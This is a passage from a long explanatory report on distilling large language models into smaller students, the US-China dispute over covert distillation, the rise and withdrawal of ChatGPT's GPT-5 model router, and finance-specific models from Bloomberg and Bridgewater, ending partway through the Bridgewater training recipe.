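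By 2026 on-policy distillation was common in large projects. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. The hedge fund Bridgewater also used it for a document filter.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek used the simplest method, fine-tuning on text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a partly trained version of R1 answered each reasoning problem several times, and the team kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, reusing some from its earlier general model, DeepSeek-V3. The full set had 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the examples and 92 percent of the tokens.

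Four of the students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. DeepSeek trained each one on the examples for two or three passes and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns show programming scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
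|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% | 717 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
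| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |

The smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on contest mathematics (AIME), but about half as high on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and 16 points lower on science questions, so its success was narrow. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered without long reasoning, which makes them weak baselines on AIME.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without training on a larger model's outputs. It gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 and 57.2 percent. But similar training had raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6 to 77.9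 percent. The smaller model could learn good solutions much more easily from examples than by searching for them itself.

The comparison was unequal because the distilled model benefited from all the computation that went into R1. A better reinforcement learning method might also have narrowed the gap. The researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

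DeepSeek later distilled an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B, which scored 86 percent on AIME 2024, according to Thinking Machines Lab. That is above the original R1's score and 30 points above the 7-billion-parameter student's. Both the teacher and the base model had improved, so the score doesn't show how much the distillation itself had improved. The problems had also been public for longer, which gave them more time to get into training data.

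### When distillation beats ordinary training

A developer with a fixed amount of computation could spend it on a teacher and a student, or train the small model directly on ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared these options during pretraining, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at Apple. They found that a student's loss follows

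*L*(student) = *L*(teacher) + *g* × (*A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ)ᶜ,

where *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens it trains on, and *A*, *B*, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the experiments. The teacher's size matters only through its loss. The factor *g* rises as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could have learned alone, because the student finds its probabilities harder to match. Past some point, a better teacher produces a worse student.

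Training a student takes much less compute if its teacher already exists. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and computing the teacher's probabilities takes about two. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, running the teacher over the student's text takes 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 58.8 × 10²⁰. With an existing teacher, the total is about three times the compute needed to train a model of the same size on the same tokens without a teacher. If the developer has to train the teacher for this one student, the total is 52 times as much. If 50 students share the teacher, its training adds only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per student.

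Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, training the small model directly always works better. If the teacher already exists, or will also serve other students or paying customers, distillation works better up to a certain amount of computation, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, direct training catches up, because with enough text the small model can learn what the teacher would have taught it.

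These results measure loss on general web text, which may understate the benefit. In one experiment in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distillation made a student 0.3 percent worse on text like its training data but 1.6 percent better on other text. The law also doesn't cover fine-tuning on reasoning, where good examples are scarce. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that distillation adds little when the student already has plenty of data, unless the teacher can provide something that is hard to learn from that data. R1's long worked solutions are a plausible example, since people rarely write down their false starts and corrections.

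### What carries over to the student

DeepSeek tested its students' reasoning but published no scores for factual recall. Distillation can affect the two differently. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied a student with 1 billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it further on selected text, either in the ordinary way or by matching a teacher's probabilities (distillation). Distillation improved its reasoning, but the student learned facts more slowly than under ordinary training. When they used distillation from the start of a new student's pretraining, a moderate amount improved both reasoning and recall.

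Their explanation is that teachers are confident about the next token in mathematics but much less so in general text. By the end of pretraining, a student trained in the ordinary way had learned 67 percent of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5 percent of those it was least certain about. Most of the facts the student had not learned were ones the teacher was unsure of. For the hardest of these, distillation pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as strongly as the text itself would have.

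The remedy was to train on the teacher's predictions where it was confident and on the original text elsewhere. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores were 71 percent higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was only a percentage point lower, a gap that disappeared after post-training. So the loss of facts isn't inevitable, but a developer needs the teacher's probabilities, not just its answers, to apply this method directly.

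The reasoning may also be less sound than one would expect from the scores. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model's reasoning step by step before and after distillation. The distilled version got more answers right, but its explanations contained more factual errors, even when both versions reached the correct answer. A clinic that uses only the final answer might accept this, but it probably shouldn't if it expects doctors to check the explanation. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a cruder failure in which small student models copied the look of long reasoning, repeated themselves and never reached an answer.

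Performance on unusual requests is harder to assess because they barely affect an average. For example, a teacher model might be right 95 percent of the time on every kind of request, while its student is right on 96 percent of common requests but only half of the rare ones. If rare requests make up 2 percent of the total, the student's average is 95.1 percent, slightly above the teacher's.

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), Wenshuo Wang collects evidence that this happens. In one study of programming models, small changes to the input that preserved its meaning exposed differences between teacher and student in up to 62 percent of cases. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed these differences. Under deliberate attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285 percent more than the teachers'. Both figures are the study's worst results, so they don't give a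 typical rate. Wang also points out that a student can lose its teacher's ability to identify questions it can't answer. This matters for any system that sends hard requests to a larger model, because the small model may have to identify those requests.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled models reproduced less of their training text than ordinary fine-tuned models and did better on new text. Losing memorized text is useful to a company whose training examples contain private records.

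### Who pays for the teacher

The examples can be cheap. Assuming a price of $2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek estimated that creating its fine-tuning data cost $10,000 of the $294,000 total for training R1 and its experimental predecessor. It used the same data for R1 and all six students. An outsider buying 4.3 billion tokens at Gemini 3.1 Pro's list price of $12 per million would pay about $52,000, plus the cost of the rejected answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) calls distillation "a dominant low-cost route to specialized capability".

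But someone has to pay to train the teacher first. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure excludes the cost of pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A company that distills a specialist avoids that expense but depends on the teacher's developer for continued access to a good model. When a better teacher comes out, the company's competitors can distill that one. Cheap distilled specialists therefore don't show that large generalists are unnecessary.

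Distillation can also reduce the income that pays for the next teacher, because the developer loses sales when customers move routine work from the teacher to a student. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese companies undermine the economics of American frontier AI when they extract abilities without paying for the computation, engineering and safety work. A developer can respond by selling small students of its own. It is well placed to do so because it already has the teacher and earns money from it, the conditions under which Busbridge and colleagues found distillation most worthwhile.

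It can also forbid others to distill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict building competing models from their models' outputs, as Reuters reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). A model that sorts one company's invoices hardly competes with Claude, but a programming model sold to the public might. The terms are difficult to enforce because a request for training data can look like any other request. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Open-weight teacher models avoid the problem of access, though their licenses can still set conditions.

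### The dispute over American models

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*). By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions over covert distillation (quoted in Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

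On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, and referred to billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. They said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026).

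China rejected the accusation the next day. Its embassy in Washington had already denied similar claims, saying Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the American complaint is about disguised access and breaches of the companies' terms.

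People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The review shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much the models gained from it.

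The volumes in the advisory are consistent with American models' outputs having played a large role in post-training. DeepSeek's student models changed as much as they did after training on only 4.3 billion tokens. That is about 0.03 percent of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, so billions of tokens from American models could not have replaced pretraining.

R1's development also points to several causes. Its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, made its large gain on AIME through reinforcement learning, without example solutions from any teacher. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pretraining. This is DeepSeek's account of one model family, while the advisory covers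 six companies and nearly two years.

Prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. They too start from general training that another company paid for, but that company chose to share the resulting model.

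## Sending each request to a suitable model: the GPT-5 router

A cheap model saves money only on the requests it can handle, so a company that runs one alongside a larger model needs a way to choose between them for each request. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used software called a router to make that choice for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using the router on all consumer plans, except to switch models for safety reasons.

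### Routers and cascades

A router reads the request and picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls a large model only if the answer looks weak.

Let *c* be the cost of a call to the cheap model and *C* the cost of a call to the large one. A router that costs *r* per request and sends a share *p* of requests to the large model has an expected cost per request of

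*r* + (1 − *p*)*c* + *pC*.

A cascade that spends *k* on checking each answer and escalates a share *e* of requests costs

*c* + *k* + *eC*.

Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per thousand requests, the large one costs $10, and the router and the checks cost almost nothing. A cascade that escalates 20 percent of requests costs $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $3 per thousand, compared with $10 for the large model alone. A router that sends the same 20 percent straight to the large model costs $2.80, because the cheap model doesn't process those requests first. With the router, users with hard requests also wait for one answer instead of two.

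The cascade saves money as long as *e* is below 1 − *c*/*C*, ignoring the cost of checking. At these prices, up to 90 percent of requests can escalate, but if the cheap model cost half as much as the large one, the limit would be 50 percent. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that small models often fail on complex tasks, and that each failure triggers a full call to the large model.

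These figures assume that every decision is right. Suppose the cheap model answers 80 percent of requests correctly, the large model answers all of them correctly, and the check catches 90 percent of the wrong answers but also rejects 10 percent of the right ones. The cascade then escalates 26 percent of requests and costs $3.60 per thousand, and 20 wrong answers per thousand pass the check. If each one costs $1 to fix, the total is $23.60, more than twice the cost of using the large model for everything. The cascade is cheaper overall only if a mistake costs less than 32 cents.

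A router has less information than a cascade because it sees the request but no answer. If it recognizes 70 percent of the hard requests and mistakenly sends 20 percent of the easy ones to the large model, it costs $3.70 per thousand requests and lets 60 wrong answers through. It costs almost the same as the cascade in model calls but makes three times as many mistakes, and each mistake would have to cost less than about 10 cents for the router to save money.

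### Early results: FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

The best-known early cascade is *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The Stanford team looked at 12 commercial models whose prices differed by up to a factor of 100. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to estimate whether an answer was right, given the question. An optimizer then chose which three models to call, in what order, and how high an answer had to score at each step.

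In the paper's example, the models classified headlines by whether they suggested that the price of gold would go up, go down or stay the same, or gave no indication. The cascade called GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the answer scored above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, whose answer needed a score above 0.37, and if that fell short, it called GPT-4. This cost 80 percent less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model because models make different mistakes. On about 6 percent of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

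The paper is better known for its claim of savings of "up to 98%". *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the 98 percent and 80 percent figures come from different settings of the same method. The higher figure is for matching the accuracy of the best single model, while the lower one is for a larger budget that also improved accuracy somewhat.

Gold headlines suit a cascade unusually well because there are only four possible answers and the team trained its scorer on headlines from the same dataset. A chat service gets open-ended requests on every subject, and often nobody can be sure which answers were right. Some other cascades don't use a trained scorer and instead have the small model check its own work, while others sample several answers and escalate if they disagree. Both methods depend on the small model's mistakes being visible in its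 own output, which distillation can make less likely.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presents a router instead, partly to avoid the delay of calling several models in turn. The router estimates the probability that a strong model would answer better than a weak one, and uses the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money but lowers quality.

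The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The team started with 80,000 of these comparisons, but any pair of models accounted for less than 0.1 percent of them. It therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by their ranking and trained on comparisons between tiers. It also paid about $700 for roughly 120,000 more comparisons judged by GPT-4.

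With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, Ong and colleagues report cutting costs by more than half without substantially reducing quality. The routers also worked on pairs of models that were not in their training data. In one example, the router recovered half of the quality gap between the two models by sending about 37 percent of requests to GPT-4, while choosing requests at random would have required sending 50 percent. Compared with sending every request to GPT-4, the router reduced GPT-4's share by about 63 percentage points, of which 50 came from accepting lower quality and about 13 from the router's predictions.

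### Learned routers against simple baselines

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of routers, usually with favorable results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods under the same conditions, with 33 models and more than 400,000 results from 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

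| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 |
| Avengers | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, with hindsight | 73.10 |
| Best model for each question, with hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router gained about 4 points over the best single model, a sixth of the 24 points it would have gained by always choosing the right model for each request. One router did worse than using the same model every time. These scores don't account for price, so a router that only matched the best model could still be worth using if it cost less.

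No router could close all of the remaining gap. If ten models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 94 percent of the time, and a chooser with hindsight gets credit for that lucky guess. The table also shows that someone who knew in advance which model was best on each dataset, and always used it there, would have gained only 5 points over using one model throughout. Within this set of models, matching the model to the type of question therefore helped fairly little. Most of the possible gain lay in telling apart questions of the same type, which routers do badly.

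*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared trained routers with nearest-neighbor lookup, which finds past questions similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. On five benchmarks, the trained routers ranked the models hardly any better than the lookup, with a gain of at most 0.006. They also had no clear advantage on hard questions, where a good prediction would help most.

One likely reason is that it is often hard to judge a question's difficulty from its wording. "Is this number prime?" is easy to answer for 91 and much harder for a number with 60 digits. "Why does this program crash?" could have a one-line answer or take a day of work, and nobody can tell which without looking at the program.

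### Long tasks and cached context

A benchmark question takes one answer, but an agent may take a hundred steps on a task, and the task can become hard halfway through. Suppose a developer asks for a small change to a login page, and after thirty easy steps the agent finds that the change breaks how the whole system stores passwords. A router could reasonably have chosen the small model based on the original request, but that model can't solve the new problem. A cascade that checks only the finished work detects the failure after incurring the cost of every step. By then the agent may also have done things that a second attempt can't undo, such as sending an email.

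Routing each step separately avoids this, but switching models can make a conversation more expensive to process. When a model reads a conversation, it computes internal values for every token, and the provider can cache these so the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next message. Providers charge much less for cached text. But the values depend on the model's parameters, so a different model can't use them and has to read the conversation from the beginning.

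Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a long conversation can make the next reply more expensive. Suppose a large model charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 if they are cached, and $25 per million output tokens, and a small model charges a fifth as much for each. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token reply costs 6.25 cents on the large model, which has the conversation in its cache, and 10.25 cents, or 64 percent more, on the small one, which doesn't. Each further reply on the small model costs only 1.25 cents, so the switch saves money overall by the second message. It can therefore make sense to move a long conversation to a cheaper model for good, but rarely for a single easy question. Some developers avoid the choice by using one model throughout and letting it call a stronger one for advice.

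### What the GPT-5 router chose between

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system meant to replace that menu. It had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. The choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. Users who reached their usage limits got a smaller version of each model.

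OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* names the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, and presents them as successors to GPT-4o and o3. All four were general models. A hard question about contract law and one about physics would both have gone to gpt-5-thinking. The router divided requests by how much computation they seemed to need, so its existence is not evidence for specialized models. The early research isn't either, since GPT-J, Mixtral and GPT-4 are all general models. In each of these systems, the only specialized part was the component that did the choosing or scoring.

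A router could send contracts to a model trained on contracts. The case for specialization would still depend on whether that model did better or cost less than a generalist on the same work.

### The launch and the backlash

The router failed on its first day. Altman wrote on August 8 that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Altman also promised to adjust how the router chose a model, show which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

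Fixing the fault didn't resolve the other complaints. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who had lost a favorite model, resented the loss of control or suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suggested that different models might be answering parts of the same query and contradicting each other, though he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

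In September OpenAI began using routing for safety as well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models partway through a conversation that became sensitive or emotional. The system decided this separately for each message.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to reasoning. After that, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* gives the reason as "to maximize choice".

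The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives a less flattering explanation from an unnamed source, who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return once the technology improved.

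The Decoder also cites cost. Soon after the launch, Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Research on routing compares routers with sending every request to the expensive model, so any router saves money. But most ChatGPT users were already on the cheap model, and for them the router could only raise costs. If it raises the expensive model's share of requests from 1 to 7 percent, and that model costs ten times as much, the average cost per request goes up by about half. OpenAI hasn't published the actual cost figures.

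These reasons don't imply that the router estimated difficulty badly. It may often have correctly identified questions that needed a slow model, even though the users asking them preferred a quick answer. The routers in the benchmarks are designed for accuracy, sometimes at a given cost, and don't account for how long a user is willing to wait.

### How ChatGPT selects models in late 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu, as The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports. On September 14 OpenAI retired the feature for these plans too.

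Users now set the amount of reasoning themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every level from "Instant" to "Extra High", and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, only at the "Pro" level. Free and Go users get a cheaper model, Luna, with a "Think" button for harder questions. When OpenAI introduced the router, it said it planned to "integrate these capabilities into a single model", and it appears to have done so for most paid chats.

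In 2025, some of the people Goldman interviewed expected routing to last. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, argued that a developer can upgrade a group of models one at a time, without retraining everything. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of TensorOpera, expected developers to alternate between connecting separate models and merging them into one. ChatGPT has so far gone through one such cycle, from a menu of models to a router and then to a single model with adjustable effort. In principle, a single model also avoids the problem with caches, because its parameters stay the same when the effort changes.

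ChatGPT still selects models automatically in some cases. It can switch models for safety, and it may fall back on another model when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. Business customers can turn on a setting that adds reasoning automatically while "Instant" is selected. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning, which shortens the wait that reportedly drove users away from the router.

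## Two finance models: BloombergGPT and Bridgewater's document filter

A router can send work to a specialist model only if someone has trained one worth using. Two large financial firms have tried to do this and published their results. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023 after training it from scratch on financial and general text. Within months, GPT-4 had beaten it on four of the five public tests where both had scores. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater retrained an open-weight general model on its own investors' judgments about documents. The new model outscored every frontier model in Bridgewater's tests and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

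### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters, a bit under a third as many as GPT-3. Most of Bloomberg's uses for a language model were financial but varied a lot, so the team wanted a model that was strong in finance and still competent elsewhere. The team collected about 709 billion tokens of text, 51 percent of them financial.

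Bloomberg has forty years of archives, but its own articles and analysis made up only 0.7 percent of the whole training set. The rest of the financial half was web pages from sites with financial content (42 percent of the whole set), news, mostly from other outlets (5.3 percent), company filings (2 percent) and press releases (1.2 percent).

The supply of financial text also limited the training. Under the scaling rules of the time, Bloomberg's computing budget called for about 1.1 trillion tokens, far more than the team had. The team could have added general text, but it didn't want the financial share to fall below half.

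Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, or some 650,000 GPU hours. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper that promotes open financial models, puts the cost at $2.67 million, or about $4.10 per GPU hour, excluding staff and data. The paper also notes that such a model can quickly go out of date as markets change and is expensive to retrain. BloombergGPT's financial training data ended in July 2022, eight months before Bloomberg announced the model.

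Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general models: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tests, against 54.4 for BLOOM, the best of the three. On general tests, BloombergGPT did about as well as expected for its size. It scored 39.2 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPT-3 scored 43.9.

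BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's private sentiment tests, in which a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a particular company or country. It averaged 62.5 on these tests, while the next best model averaged 35.8. On company news, it scored 79.6 and the others scored between 14 and 21. With only three labels to choose from, scores that low probably mean the other models kept picking the same wrong label, so the gap may be a poor measure of how much they knew about finance.

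BloombergGPT showed its financial knowledge more clearly in a test of identifying the stock ticker of each company in a text, where it averaged 64.8 and OPT averaged 58.8. BLOOM did slightly better than BloombergGPT at only picking out the names of companies, people and places. In predicting text, BloombergGPT had its largest advantage on company filings, which Wu and colleagues attribute to filings usually being PDFs that other training sets left out. This fits DatologyAI's later finding that specialized training helps most on subjects that general data covers poorly.

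The BloombergGPT paper did not compare the model with ChatGPT or GPT-4. Bloomberg also kept the model's weights private, because outsiders can sometimes extract training text from weights and Bloomberg sells access to that text. Outside researchers therefore had to rely on the scores Bloomberg published.

### GPT-4 and the older specialists

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared those scores with GPT-4's. The team, from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, used eight datasets and also included smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned for a single task. The table gives GPT-4's best result on each dataset. The last two rows show accuracy, and the others show F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

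| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model fine-tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about stocks | – | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan and credit agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named entities are related | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
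| Questions about company reports | – | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| Follow-up questions about company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, scored slightly higher than BloombergGPT on that task. The comparison on news headlines is inexact, because Li and colleagues used a version of the data with six labels, while Bloomberg used nine. But on the follow-up questions, which require calculations from financial tables, GPT-4 led by 33 points.

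The single-task models still did better on headlines, names and relations. Li and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to give answers people like did little to improve its ability to label text according to a fixed scheme. A task-specific model learns the scheme from thousands of examples, but it can do very badly when those examples don't resemble the text it is tested on. The best model at finding names was a simple statistical one trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test. The same kind of model trained on general data scored 17.2, well below GPT-4.

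The general models did better on questions that needed reasoning. ChatGPT, which was weaker than GPT-4, did worse than the fine-tuned model on short calculations but better on problems with more than two steps, where it got 32 percent right and the fine-tuned model got 23 percent. Both did far worse than the human experts, who answered 91 percent of all the questions correctly.

The scores show that filling half the training set with financial text was not enough to make up for the advantages of a better general model, but they don't show that the financial text was worthless. Li and colleagues think GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, and it also had post-training that BloombergGPT lacked. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on Bloomberg's private tests, where BloombergGPT had looked strongest.

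Bloomberg seems to have reached a similar view. Wayne Barlow, its head of terminal products, told A-Team Insight in April 2026 that BloombergGPT "was a research model" and that no Bloomberg product uses it (*Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*). ASKB, the AI assistant for Bloomberg's terminals, combines commercial models, open-weight models and some smaller models that Bloomberg builds itself. Barlow said a layer of the system may need a small model for speed, and that elsewhere the company picks the best model for each task. So Bloomberg still builds specialized models, but for particular jobs rather than for finance as a whole.

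### Bridgewater's six tasks

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, started from a much narrower problem. Its investors receive more articles, research reports and emails than they can read, and the firm wanted a model to sort them. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Bridgewater's work with Thinking Machines Lab on six tasks its investors routinely do.

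In three of the tasks, the model makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether an article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, or whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three tasks concern document layout. The model finds where boilerplate, the text that repeats from issue to issue, begins in a document or an email. It also decides whether a research document contains any one-off analysis and finds the last page of that analysis.

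Investors find these decisions easy but have trouble explaining them. In one example from the study, an article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China is relevant and one about his claim to Greenland is not, though both are about geopolitics and money.

With a prompt that only stated the task, frontier models got about half the answers right. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and changed how some questions were asked. For example, sorting articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant" worked better than a yes or no. The middle category covers news such as a small company's stock market debut, which is financial but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies.

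| Model | Release date (2026) | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Using software to rewrite the prompts brought no further gain. All five models stayed below 80 percent, the level at which Bridgewater's investors said they would trust such a system in daily work.

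### Correcting the labels

To train its own model, Bridgewater needed thousands of correctly labeled documents. It first bought labels from outside contractors who weren't investment experts, but many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. Having investors check every document would have cost too much.

Su and colleagues therefore trained a model on the contractors' labels and had it answer the same examples again. When the model's answer differed from the contractor's label, an investor decided the label. A difference meant that either the case was hard or the contractor's label was inconsistent with the others.

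A hypothetical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model's labels differ from 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. The investors then review 1,625 documents instead of 10,000 and correct 1,200 errors, which leaves 3 percent of the labels wrong.

The method works best on careless mistakes. If the contractors had marked every small stock market debut as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those cases. Su and colleagues used the method to clean only the training data and measured the final accuracy on separate documents.

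### The training recipe

The base model was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight, general-purpose model from Alibaba. At 235 billion parameters, it is far too large to count as a small model, but Su and colleagues attribute its low running cost relative to frontier models to its size. It started at 44.8 percent accuracy on the six tasks.

The team first used GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25 before any rescaling. This training raised accuracy to 73.5 percent.

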